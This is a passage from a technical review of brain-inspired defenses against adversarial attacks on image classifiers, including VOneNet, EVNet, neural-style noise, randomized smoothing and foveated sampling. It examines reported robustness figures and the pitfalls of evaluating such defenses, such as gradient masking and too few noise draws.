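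Su and Kempe's alternative was a wavelet scattering transform. It filters the image with striped patches of several sizes and orientations, takes the magnitude of each response, and averages it over a small neighborhood. It then filters the magnitudes again to recover some of the detail that averaging loses. The filter settings are derived mathematically. They added Gaussian noise of constant size to the output and tuned only the noise level.

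They placed each front end before the same kind of small convolutional network and attacked the models with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, averaging ten gradients per step for the noisy networks. They also ran the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which also averages gradients. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
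| V1 front end without noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Scattering, noise 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Scattering, noise 0.2 | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Adversarially trained | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

Under PGD, the V1 network scored 9.5 percent, less than a third of the adversarially trained network's accuracy. Random guessing among ten classes would score roughly the same, but an attack can push a network well below chance, and the undefended baseline scored zero. The scattering network did much better, reaching 24.8 percent at best, though with enough noise to cut its clean accuracy to 46.1 percent. With less noise, its clean accuracy was close to the V1 network's, and its accuracy under PGD was still about twice that of the V1 network.

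The ranking is different in the AutoAttack column, with the V1 network slightly ahead of adversarial training and the scattering network far ahead of both. Those numbers can't be accurate measures of robustness, because AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD does. It did for the two networks in the table that have no noise, but it left accuracy on the noisy networks 15 to 19 points higher than PGD did, which suggests that noise disrupted the AutoAttack run even with gradient averaging.

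Another of Su and Kempe's networks combined the V1 filters with constant Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 7.2 percent under AutoAttack but only 0.01 percent under PGD, a simpler attack, so nearly all the images that withstood AutoAttack were still vulnerable.

Readers should therefore take the lower number in each row. Su and Kempe use AutoAttack to check that the robustness is genuine, but it does not confirm that here. The PGD figures for the noisy networks are also only upper limits, because twenty steps with ten draws each is a modest attack. A stronger one could lower both the scattering network's 24.8 percent and the V1 network's 9.5 percent.

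The two front ends have a lot in common, although the paper's title suggests a contest between mathematics and biology. Scattering wavelets closely resemble Gabor filters, and taking the magnitude of a wavelet response is essentially what a model complex cell does. The front ends differ most clearly in their output. The V1 front end passed on 512 channels at the full 32 by 32 resolution, while the scattering transform passed on 243 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, so it had averaged away much more detail about position. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that averaging from the effect of the filters. The network also had only three convolutional layers and misclassified four in ten clean images with the V1 front end, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger networks.

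### Adding a retina and a thalamus

In an animal, V1 receives signals already processed by the retina and the LGN. Piper and colleagues therefore put a model of both in front of the V1 block and call the combined networks EVNets (Early Vision Networks). The new stage has only four channels. Three compare colors and imitate parvocellular (P) cells, which carry fine detail and color. The fourth responds only to brightness and imitates magnocellular (M) cells.

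The stage begins with light adaptation, which subtracts the picture's mean brightness $\bar x$ from every pixel value and divides by it:

$$x_{\text{LA}} = \frac{x - \bar x}{\bar x}$$

A photograph and a copy at half the brightness come out identical. Next comes a filter that compares a small spot with its surroundings. It is the difference between a narrow and a broad bell-shaped curve, with radii $r_c$ and $r_s$, and the constant $k$ sets the strength of the surround:

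$$w(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{r_c^2}\right) - k\,\exp\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{r_s^2}\right)$$

The stage then divides each filter output $d$ by a measure of the contrast nearby, so that a faint edge in a dull region counts for more than it otherwise would:

$$d_{\text{CN}} = \frac{d}{\left(c_{50} + \sqrt{d^2 * w_{\text{CN}}}\right)^{n}}$$

Here $w_{\text{CN}}$ is a blurring filter that sets the size of the neighborhood, while $c_{50}$ and $n$ control how strongly contrast affects the output. The stage also adds noise, so the V1 block adds less than usual to make the total noise match recordings from V1.

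Piper and colleagues searched automatically for settings that would reproduce six measured properties of LGN neurons. The match was close for some properties and poor for others. The P cells' center radius was 0.041 degrees against a target of 0.042, but the radius over which light excites the cell was 0.094 degrees against a target of 0.236.

They attacked the networks with 64 steps of PGD on 5,000 ImageNet images, averaging ten gradients per step. At a budget of 1/255, averaging 64 gradients instead of ten lowered accuracy only slightly. The table shows the percentage of images that networks built on ResNet-50 classified correctly at each L-infinity budget.

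| Network | Clean | 1/1020 | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4 | 23.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| VOneNet | 72.9 | 62.6 | 30.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| EVNet | 70.4 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The extra stage raised accuracy by 8.4 points against attacks of one brightness step (1/255) and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, both brain-inspired networks failed on at least 97 percent of pictures. The front end also works with other networks, but with a larger loss of clean accuracy. In EfficientNet-B0, it raised accuracy at 1/255 from 2.0 to 31.1 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 68.1 to 61.4 percent.

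The paper gives two different sets of L2 budgets: 0.15, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 in the text, and 0.15, 0.6, 2.4 and 9.6 in the results table. The table is probably right, because its budgets increase by a factor of four each time, as the L-infinity and L1 budgets do. The accuracies also fit the table. VOneNet scored 4.2 percent at the third L2 budget and 3.9 percent at the third L1 budget, and such similar declines would be surprising if the L2 budget had doubled while the L1 budget had quadrupled. EVNet's 7.4 percent at the third L2 budget is low whichever set is correct.

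Piper and colleagues also trained EVNet with PRIME, a method that distorts training images in many ways. Their claim that the combination beats adversarial training holds for their overall score, which averages accuracy under attack, on corrupted images, and on drawings, cartoons and other unusual renderings. On the twelve attacks alone, adversarial training averaged 31.3 percent accuracy, compared with 30.7 for EVNet with PRIME and 28.3 for plain EVNet.

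Even that near-tie depends on the weaker attacks. Against the six strongest, plain EVNet averaged 2.7 percent. If the adversarially trained network did as well against the six weaker attacks as Dapello and colleagues had found, it must have averaged about 10 percent against the six strongest.

Removing the V1 block from EVNet and retraining the network had surprisingly little effect on the overall score, which fell from 44.6 to 44.3 percent. Clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images each rose by about a point, but accuracy under attack at 1/255 fell from 38.8 to 34.3 percent. That was still higher than VOneNet's 30.4 percent, so at this attack budget the four noisy retinal channels left in EVNet gave better protection than VOneNet's 512 noisy Gabor channels.

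Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) found a similar pattern for ordinary image corruption in an earlier version of the work, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. They used noise-free front ends on small images and ran no adversarial attacks. In a ResNet-18, a retina stage improved accuracy on corrupted images by 12.7 percent relative to the standard network, a V1 stage by 10.3 percent, and the two together by 18.1 percent.

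More biological detail did not reliably help in EVNet. Removing light adaptation raised accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255 from 38.8 to 42.1 percent, and removing the M-cell channel or the contrast step changed it by less than two points. Removing the color channels hurt recognition in general, lowering clean accuracy to 60.7 percent. When Piper and colleagues removed the retinal noise and strengthened the V1 noise to compensate, accuracy at 1/255 dropped to 28.2 percent, slightly below VOneNet's. The retinal filters therefore gave no extra protection at this budget without retinal noise.

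### Whether the filters must match real neurons

In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) argue that V1 filters should follow the exact statistics of monkey neurons. It is hard to see why if an engineer can replace the filters with wavelets, or drop the V1 block from EVNet, with little loss. Marques was a joint first author of both this paper and the original VOneNet study, in which sampling filter parameters uniformly made no measurable difference under attack.

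The newer experiment compared two versions of the V1 front end on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes. One version drew its filter settings from the measured distributions. The other drew each setting uniformly and independently from the same range. The researchers removed the noise from both, trained each version four times with a ResNet-18 behind it, and tested the networks on 15 common corruptions. The uniform version did worse on all 15. Its average accuracy was 21.8 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for the version with measured distributions, a relative drop of 8.72 percent. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 22.1 percent, so on this test the V1 front end improved accuracy only when its filters followed the measured distributions.

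Barbulescu and colleagues also offer an explanation. Uniform sampling produces many very small filters with very fine stripes, a combination almost absent from real V1. These filters respond strongly to most images. To estimate each filter group's influence, the researchers multiplied the number of filters by their average response and by the weight the next layer gave them. Similar filters received similar weights in the two networks, but different groups had the most influence. In the uniform network, the small, fine-striped filters had an outsized influence.

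The two studies conflict less than the newer one's title suggests. In both, uniform sampling did worse on corrupted images, by 2.1 points in the newer experiment and 1.1 in the original. The newer front end also included stripes about twice as fine as the original's, which may have led uniform sampling to produce more unhelpful filters. Only the original study tested attacks, and its networks with uniform and measured distributions were equally robust to them. "Robustness" in the title of Barbulescu and colleagues' newer study therefore refers only to image corruption.

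Comparing two distributions also doesn't show that the measured one is "necessary." If small filters with very fine stripes cause the problem, a designer might get the same benefit by leaving them out and sampling everything else uniformly, which none of these studies tried. For robustness to attack, the scattering network is evidence against the claim, because it used no V1 measurements and still did better than the V1 model under the same PGD test. Designers of such a front end may as well use the measured distributions, which come with the public VOneNet code and help a little with corrupted images, but there is no evidence so far that they improve robustness to attack.

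## Adding random noise modeled on neurons

VOneNet's robustness to attack depends far more on its noise than on its exact choice of filters. Dapello and colleagues set the noise variance equal to the mean response, as in real V1 neurons and in a Poisson process, the standard model of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the mean is $\mu$ spikes, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu}$, so the noise is larger relative to the response when the response is weak.

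VOneNet's average response is 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds. At that average, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, about 1.8 times the signal. A Poisson neuron with this mean would stay silent on 72 percent of presentations, fire once on 23 percent, and fire more than once on 4 percent. Over 200 milliseconds, the mean rises to 1.38 spikes and the standard deviation to only 1.17, so the signal is slightly larger than the noise. The choice of window had little effect on the network's accuracy.

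The network uses Gaussian noise instead of drawing whole-number spike counts, which would leave an attack with no gradient to use. The Gaussian draws have the same mean and variance as a Poisson distribution but a different shape. At the average response, about 28 percent of them are negative, which is impossible for a real spike count.

### Real protection and spoiled gradients

Noise can raise accuracy under attack in three ways. During training, it varies the responses that later layers receive each time a picture is shown, so those layers learn to tolerate variation. During use, noise can hide a perturbation. For example, an attack that raises a unit's mean response from 0.32 to 0.37 spikes shifts it by less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Noise also corrupts the gradient that the attacker follows. Only this last effect is gradient masking, because the attacker can undo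 it by averaging the gradient over repeated runs.

Noise can hide only so much of an attack, because later layers pool many units. If an attack shifts each of 10,000 units by 0.05 spikes and a later layer averages them, the average also shifts by 0.05, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0057. The shift is then nearly nine standard deviations and easy to detect.

Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off at different stages to see where the robustness came from. Removing it throughout lowered white-box accuracy by 30.6 points, to 20.5 percent, but raised accuracy on clean images by 2.6 points. At an L-infinity budget of 1/255, accuracy dropped from 30.3 percent to about 1 percent.

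The more revealing test used a network trained with noise but attacked and tested without it, so no randomness could hide a perturbation or spoil a gradient. This network kept over half of VOneNet's 34.7-point gain over an ordinary ResNet-50, which puts its accuracy at about 34 percent or higher. The network that never had noise reached 20.5 percent, so training with noise accounts for at least 13 points of real robustness. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and follows the network's decision boundary toward the original, gave nearly the same scores as PGD. The remaining gain, which appears only when the noise is on during the attack, could come from hiding the perturbation, masking the gradient, or both.

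This effect depends on where the noise is added. Training on noisy and restyled pictures raised white-box accuracy by only 0.9 points. VOneNet's full V1 block raised the mean of accuracy under attack and accuracy on corrupted images by 18 points. Adding V1-style noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 raised that mean by less than 9 points, and using the V1 filters without noise raised it by about 3.4, so more than 5 points came from combining the filters with noise.

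It is unclear why the combination works. Trainable filters may adapt to the noise by copying the same signal into several channels, which fixed Gabor filters cannot do. Results from VOneNets with 64 to 1,024 channels loosely fit this idea. The networks with 64 and 128 channels, which give the next layer fewer noisy responses to average, were the most robust to attack, although more channels improved clean accuracy.

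### How many draws an attack needs

EOT reduces the error that noise adds to the gradient. If the error in one draw has a standard deviation of $s$, the error in the average of $n$ independent draws is

$$s_n = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The table below uses the earlier example of a pixel value whose true gradient is 0.1, with an error of 1 in a single draw. Its last column is the share of correct signs minus the share of wrong ones. If every pixel value matters equally, this difference is the increase in loss from one step, as a fraction of the increase from a step with the exact gradient.

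| Draws per step | Remaining error | Correct signs | Effect of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84% | 68% |

Ten draws remove about two thirds of the error but take ten times the computation, and 100 draws remove nine tenths but take 100 times the computation. Taking more steps can partly make up for using fewer draws, because errors in successive steps partly cancel. The right number of draws depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradient, so a tester has to keep adding draws until accuracy stops falling.

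Ten noise draws per step were nearly enough to attack VOneNet at 1/255, lowering its accuracy to 30.3 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for a single draw. Dapello and colleagues then attacked 500 images with different step sizes and up to 128 draws. The strongest setting lowered accuracy from 29.1 to 26.0 percent, and using more than 16 draws did not lower it further. Raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by another half point, while restarts had no effect. The published figure was thus about three points too high, but an ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 0.8 percent on the same test.

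That result does not carry over to larger budgets. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a randomized defense that filters images, using 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 5.8 points at 1/255 but by about 19 points at 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy fell by 6.3 points between 10 and 20 draws, and more draws might have lowered it further. The number of draws therefore matters a great deal for noisy networks that seem to do well at 8/255, though it hardly matters for VOneNet, whose accuracy is already close to zero at 4/255.

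Some recent evaluations still use very few random draws. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomized network with oscillating units, after 100 steps of PGD with five restarts and five draws per step. Accuracy declined steadily from 79.8 percent at 10 steps, which the paper treats as a sign of informative gradients. But the number of draws stayed at five as the steps increased, so the result cannot show whether five are enough. Popovic and colleagues found that noise in a network's weights seemed to help under ordinary PGD but proved harmful when the attack averaged 25 draws.

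Attackers who see only a network's scores, not its gradients, can also average the noise away if they have enough queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) re-tested three defenses meant to hinder such attackers by adding noise to a network's input, internal features or output. The test used Square, the random-search attack included in AutoAttack, and averaged the network's scores over repeated queries. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded almost 80 percent of the time against input noise and about 70 percent against feature and output noise.

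Averaging gradients over random draws helps an attack only with the problems that noise causes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a defense that combines several predictions with an operation called CrossMax. The defense kept 61.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The researchers then removed CrossMax, ran PGD with EOT on the simplified network, and transferred the altured images to the full defense, whose accuracy fell to around 20 to 30 percent. CrossMax had been masking the gradients, which averaging over more draws would not have fixed.

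Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, showed mathematically that averaging over more random draws strengthens an attack, but even unlimited averaging cannot cancel the randomness completely, because the attacker computes the perturbation on one set of draws and the network classifies the image with another. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) goes further and calls EOT a form of transfer attack, because the attacker targets an average network and then faces a single random version of it. It concludes that EOT is not a sufficient test.

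Whether this gap counts as real protection depends on the attacker. If the network draws fresh, unpredictable noise each time, the attacker's uncertainty is part of the system, and a perturbation that fails on most draws counts as a failed attack. If the attacker can learn the random seed or resubmit the image until the network misclassifies it, the protection shrinks or disappears. An evaluation should therefore report accuracy both with fresh noise and with fixed noise known to the attacker.

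### What noise does inside the network

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied how noise protects a network. They treated each layer's response as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Showing a noisy network the same picture repeatedly produces a cloud of points, and showing it slightly perturbed copies produces another. If the clouds overlap, the later layers have already learned to give the perturbed responses the right label, because the same responses arose from noise during training.

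The researchers summarized the clouds by their capacity, $\alpha = P/N$, where $P$ is the largest number of clouds that a flat boundary can reliably split into two arbitrary groups and $N$ is the number of features. Single points have a capacity of 2, and wide or tangled clouds have less. In VOneNet, noise alone reduced the capacity for unaltered pictures to 0.13 at the V1 block. The capacity recovered to 0.91 by the last layer before the classifier, so the layers in between had removed much of the noise.

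Adversarial training works differently. When the researchers perturbed pictures by up to 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept the resulting cloud at a nearly constant width from layer to layer, while in VOneNet the cloud widened, as it did in an ordinary ResNet-50. But for smaller perturbations, which VOneNet still classified well, its capacity was about the same for perturbed pictures as for clean ones. The attack added little to the variation the noise already caused.

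In a more direct test, the researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish a network's responses to a picture from its responses to perturbed copies of it. The classifier made more errors as the perturbations shrank and the noise grew, which is what one would expect if the overlap explanation is correct. However, the perturbations came from FGSM without gradient averaging, because the researchers wanted varied examples rather than the worst ones. For the ImageNet network, they also compressed the V1 block's 1.6 million outputs into 5,000 random combinations. This discards much of the signal that a later layer could pool, so the test may overstate the overlap.

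More noise hides larger perturbations but also makes images of different classes harder to tell apart. The group trained small CIFAR-10 networks with V1-style filters and Gaussian noise whose standard deviation ranged from 0.01 to 10, against a mean response of 0.42. As the noise increased, clean accuracy fell, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The attacks averaged over 64 noise draws at each step, which makes masking a less likely explanation for the peak.

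The same pattern appeared in a model of hearing. The researchers added Gaussian noise to a simulated cochlea, the part of the inner ear that splits sound into frequencies, and trained a network on its output to recognize 793 spoken words. Robustness peaked when the noise was about as large as the average response. Under L-infinity attacks on the sound wave, the network with that much noise did only slightly worse than an adversarially trained one, and it took 18 hours to train instead of 114. Adversarial training did better against L2 attacks. As in VOneNet, adding noise only during training helped, and keeping it on during testing helped further.

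### Which features of neural noise matter

Making the noise variance depend on the mean, as VOneNet does to imitate neurons, seems to add little robustness at small attack budgets. In the 2021 study, switching to Gaussian noise of one fixed size for all units made the ImageNet network only marginally less robust. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Poisson-like noise needed less tuning because accuracy under attack leveled off at high noise levels instead of falling. Su and Kempe saw a much larger difference at 8/255, where their V1 network with constant noise scored almost zero under PGD. Their dataset, network and noise setting all differed, so the budget may not be the reason.

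Real neurons also share some of their noise, whereas VOneNet's units vary independently. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compared noise that is correlated across units with independent noise. Under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, accuracy was 33 percent with correlated noise, 8 percent with independent noise whose size varied between units, 4 percent with equal independent noise, and zero without noise. Correlated noise also gave the highest accuracy under rotation, changes in brightness and partial obstruction. Gradient masking cannot explain that gain because these changes don't use the attacker's gradient. It could still explain some of the lead under AutoPGD if correlated noise disturbs gradients more than independent noise does. A separate sweep over noise draws for each kind of noise would test this.

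### Noise that comes with a proof

Randomized smoothing is an engineering method that also relies on noise, but it gives a guarantee instead of a score against known attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ directly to the pixels, classify many noisy copies of the picture, and return the most common answer. Suppose the network gives the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change with an L2 length below $R$ can alter the smoothed answer:

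$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is 0.32 for a network that gives the top class on 90 percent of noisy copies and 0.58 for one that does so on 99 percent. The proof makes no assumption about the network, and it covers attacks not yet invented.

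The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results with a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet pictures. Certified accuracy is the percentage of pictures classified correctly with a guarantee that the classification won't change within the given radius. The last column converts the radius to an L-infinity budget by dividing by 388, the square root of the number of pixel values.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | L-infinity budget covered |
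|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 | 2.0/255 |

The method lowers clean accuracy and requires a great deal of computation. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly, so the method estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds. Each certificate still has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. Classifying a picture without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system gave no answer for 12 percent of pictures.

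This theorem does not cover VOneNet as it stands, because VOneNet adds noise to V1 responses instead of pixels, varies the size of the noise with the image, and answers after a single draw without a vote. Its 30.3 percent accuracy under attack at 1/255 is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. Smoothing guarantees at least 19 percent at that budget, because a radius of 2.0 covers it, but its clean accuracy is 57 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for VOneNet. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would need a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

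## Sampling the image as the eye does

VOneNet filters every part of a picture in the same detail, whereas the eye sees sharply and in full color only around the fixation point, where a person is looking. Researchers call this foveation, after the fovea, the small pit at the center of the retina. People make up for their coarse peripheral vision by moving their eyes in quick jumps called saccades, so they usually recognize a scene from several fixations.

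This kind of sampling could help a defense in two ways. Coarse sampling might remove the fine patterns that many attacks rely on, and a change that fools the network at one fixation might fail at the next.

### How detail falls with distance

The log-polar transform is a simple mathematical model of foveation. It describes each pixel $(x, y)$ by its distance and direction from the fixation point $(x_f, y_f)$, and takes the logarithm of the distance:

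$$\rho = \ln\sqrt{(x-x_f)^2+(y-y_f)^2} \qquad\qquad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(y-y_f,\; x-x_f)$$

The transform samples the image at equal steps of $\rho$ and $\theta$. Each step in $\rho$ multiplies the distance from the fixation point by the same factor, so the gaps between samples grow in proportion to that distance.

Suppose a sampler takes samples along 128 directions from the center of an image 224 pixels wide. At $r$ pixels from the center, neighboring samples are $2\pi r/128$ pixels apart, which is about one pixel at $r = 20$, three at $r = 61$ and five at $r = 102$. Between $r = 20$ and the edge of the image, about 4,500 samples replace 38,000 pixels.

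Suppose an attacker adds a fine checkerboard that raises one pixel by 8/255 and lowers the next by the same amount. Near the fixation point, each sample covers about one pixel, so the checkerboard keeps its full strength. At a distance of 102, each sample averages a block of 5 by 5 pixels. Twelve of the 25 changes cancel twelve others, which leaves an average change of 0.32/255. But if the attacker raises the whole block by 8/255, the sample also rises by 8/255. Coarse sampling therefore removes only fine patterns, and an attacker who knows about it can put the whole perturbation into coarse ones.

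This protection requires averaging. A sampler that reads a single pixel from each block gives none, because the attacker can change that pixel by the full 8/255.

### What the attacker knows about the fixation

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) proposed the earliest of these defenses in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. By "foveation" they meant cutting out one region of the picture, resizing it and classifying it, without varying the resolution within it. They tested it with attacks that searched for the smallest change that pushed the correct label out of the network's top five guesses. One of these attacks reduced AlexNet's top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 78.4 to 0.5 percent. Cropping the attacked pictures to the object restored it to 78.0 percent, while averaging over three crops chosen by a model that predicts where people look gave 70.8 percent.

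Luo and colleagues explain this by treating the network's score as roughly linear for small changes. If $T$ is the crop and $w$ the network's effective weights, then

$$f(T(x+\delta)) \approx w \cdot T(x) + w \cdot T(\delta)$$

The network has learned from objects at many sizes and positions, so the crop barely affects the first term. The perturbation $\delta$ works only if it lines up with the weights, and moving or resizing it spoils the alignment.

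The recovery is less impressive than it looks. The best crops came from boxes that people had drawn around the correct object, which a deployed system would not have. The perturbations were only just large enough to fool the uncropped network, so a small disturbance could undo them. Fooling the network after a crop took perturbations about five to eight times larger.

Most importantly, the attacker did not know which crop the network would use. When Luo and colleagues computed the perturbation on the cropped object, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 1.8 percent. Shifting the crop at random restored it to 76.8 percent, and they concluded that a defender could always switch to a different crop. But they tested only perturbations made for a single view, and an attacker can prepare for a different crop by averaging the gradient over many possible crops, as in EOT.

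If a network always uses the same fixations, an attacker can compute the gradient through every view and run ordinary PGD on the combined output. Having to fool several views with one perturbation may still make the attack harder, but averaging over ordinary crops would too. In some networks the fixations depend on the image, so a perturbation might also steer the gaze toward an uninformative region.

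### Resampling the picture like a retina

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two methods that do vary the resolution. The first, "retinal fixations," resamples a 320-pixel image so that sample density falls exponentially with distance from the fixation point. The output has the same dimensions as the original, but the center is magnified and the surroundings are squeezed.

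The second method, "cortical fixations," imitates the range of receptive-field sizes in V1. It takes four square crops around the fixation point, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and shrinks the larger three to 40 by 40. A separate branch of the network processes each crop, and a final layer combines the results.

Both methods used random fixation points during training. At test time they used five fixed points, one at the center and one toward each corner, and averaged the class scores. The attacks used these same five points and backpropagated gradients through the sampling.

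On ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the retinal network kept 84.0 percent accuracy under five steps of PGD at an L-infinity budget of 1.3/255. Its accuracy fell to 60.0 percent at 2.6/255, 23.6 percent at 5.1/255 and 1.4 percent at 12.8/255. The scoring was lenient, because an attack counted as successful only if it pushed the correct class out of the network's top three predictions. With ten classes, a random ranking would put the correct class in the top three 30 percent of the time.

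The networks did not show the usual signs of gradient masking. At a perturbation size of 1.3/255, the retinal network was 93 percent accurate on images made to fool an ordinary ResNet and 56 percent accurate under direct attack, though the two figures use different success criteria. Increasing PGD from 5 to 20 steps hardly changed the networks' advantage over the baselines, and a large enough perturbation reduced accuracy to zero. On the full ImageNet dataset, retinal sampling raised clean accuracy from 59.5 to 62.9 percent, while cortical sampling lowered it to 56.3 percent.

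On this evidence, both methods protect the network, but only against small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy fell to about zero at a perturbation budget of 12.8/255, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 31.3 percent accuracy under the same five-step attack.

### Blurring the periphery

R-Blur, short for Retina Blur, leaves every pixel in place and blurs the picture more heavily farther from the fixation point. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the steps:

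1. Add Gaussian noise to the picture to imitate unreliable photoreceptors.
2. Make a color copy and a gray copy.
3. Measure each pixel's distance from the fixation point, using the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances, and convert it to an estimated acuity $D$ for each copy.
4. Blur each copy with a Gaussian filter whose width at each pixel is $\sigma = 0.05\,W(1-D)$, where $W$ is the width of the visual field in pixels.
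5. Blend the copies, so that color dominates near the fixation point and gray farther out.

In a 224-pixel field, an acuity of 0.5 gives a $\sigma$ of 5.6 pixels. The widest filter that Shah and Raj used had a $\sigma$ of 10.9 pixels. A Gaussian filter multiplies the strength of a ripple that repeats every $p$ pixels by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2)$. The widest filter almost entirely removes a ripple that repeats every 8 pixels, but leaves 56 percent of the strength of one that repeats every 64 pixels.

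R-Blur used random fixations in training. At test time, DeepGaze-III, a program that predicts where people look, chose five fixations in turn, and the network averaged its scores over them. Shah and Raj attacked the network with 25 steps of AutoPGD at L-infinity budgets of about 0.5, 1 and 2/255 and at several L2 budgets up to 2. They also re-tested the retinal sampling of Reddy and colleagues and the V1 front end of VOneNet with the same small ResNet. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures each network classified correctly, averaged over the attacks in the third column.

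| Network | Clean | Under attack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3 | 0.1 | 33.6 |
| Five rotated, shifted or sheared views | 68.3 | 2.0 | 30.8 |
| Retinal sampling | 67.7 | 2.2 | 32.5 |
| V1 front end | 68.7 | 11.9 | 35.8 |
| R-Blur | 60.5 | 17.2 | 39.0 |
| Adversarially trained at about 2/255 | 61.3 | 43.5 | 34.2 |

R-Blur was the most robust of the brain-inspired networks, but it was far behind adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also slightly lower, so it beat adversarial training only on corrupted images in these tests. On ImageNet and Ecoset, another large set of photographs, it kept 35 to 44 percent accuracy at the smallest budgets and 18 to 22 percent at 1/255 or an L2 length of 1. Shah and Raj found that using the correct answer to pick the best fixation for each image would bring clean accuracy within 2 percent of the ordinary network's.

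When Shah and Raj tested retinal sampling on a thousand classes, with a stronger attack and only the first guess counted, it did about as well as averaging five slightly distorted copies of the picture. They were testing a rival method, so they may not have found its best settings, but the earlier success on ten classes does not automatically carry over.

Shah and Raj also ran the randomized smoothing procedure on R-Blur. They obtained certified accuracies close to its accuracy under attack and take this as confirmation that the robustness is real. But the certificate covers only the smoothed version of R-Blur, not the network as normally used. The more useful finding is that R-Blur trained without noise kept over half the certified accuracy of the version trained with noise, so blurring and fading the colors contribute some of that accuracy.

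Gant, Banburski and Deza tried a related idea in 2021, replacing textures in the periphery of the image with others that look the same in human peripheral vision. Shah and Raj report that the resulting network was 40 percent accurate under five steps of PGD at 1.3/255. R-Blur reached nearly 50 percent under a longer attack at 2/255, but on ten classes of Ecoset, so the figures are comparable only if the datasets were equally hard.

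More recent work has moved toward learning where to look. Liu, Tso and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vision Robustness to Adversarial Attacks through Foveal-Peripheral and Saccadic Mechanisms*, combined foveated sampling with a network that predicts the missing parts of the scene. They report strong robustness with random saccades and more with trained ones. Their conference abstract doesn't name the attack or give accuracies or perturbation budgets, so the claim is weak evidence so far.

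### Whether plain blurring or cropping would do as well

Both Reddy and colleagues and Shah and Raj tested simpler alternatives, and in both studies the foveated version did better.

Reddy and colleagues compared their methods with a network that averaged its scores over five ordinary crops. At a budget of 2.6/255 on the ten-class dataset, retinal sampling was consistently more robust than this network. Enlarging the crops back to full size made the network less robust than the best baseline, and blurring the crops helped only a little. Shrinking one large crop helped more than blurring, but less than the complete cortical method, which uses four scales. Splitting a network into branches without giving them different scales did not help.

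They conclude that uneven sampling is what matters in the retinal network. The control does not quite establish this, because cropping and enlarging a picture removes detail by cutting off the edges, while retinal sampling coarsens the whole periphery. A closer match would shrink the picture evenly until it had lost as much detail as the retinal version.

Shah and Raj blurred the whole image uniformly with a $\sigma$ of 10.5, almost the widest setting in R-Blur. This improved robustness very slightly and lowered clean accuracy, so uniform blurring at that strength is no substitute for R-Blur. A moderate blur would be a fairer comparison, because one that strong destroys the detail at the center that R-Blur preserves.

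On the ten-class version of Ecoset, the full R-Blur method raised accuracy under attacks of size 2/255 from near zero to 45 percent. The noise added during training contributed most to this gain, followed by the uneven blur, then the use of five fixations instead of one. Fading the colors contributed only a little. An engineer considering R-Blur should therefore first train an ordinary network on noisy pictures, then measure how much the blur improves on it.

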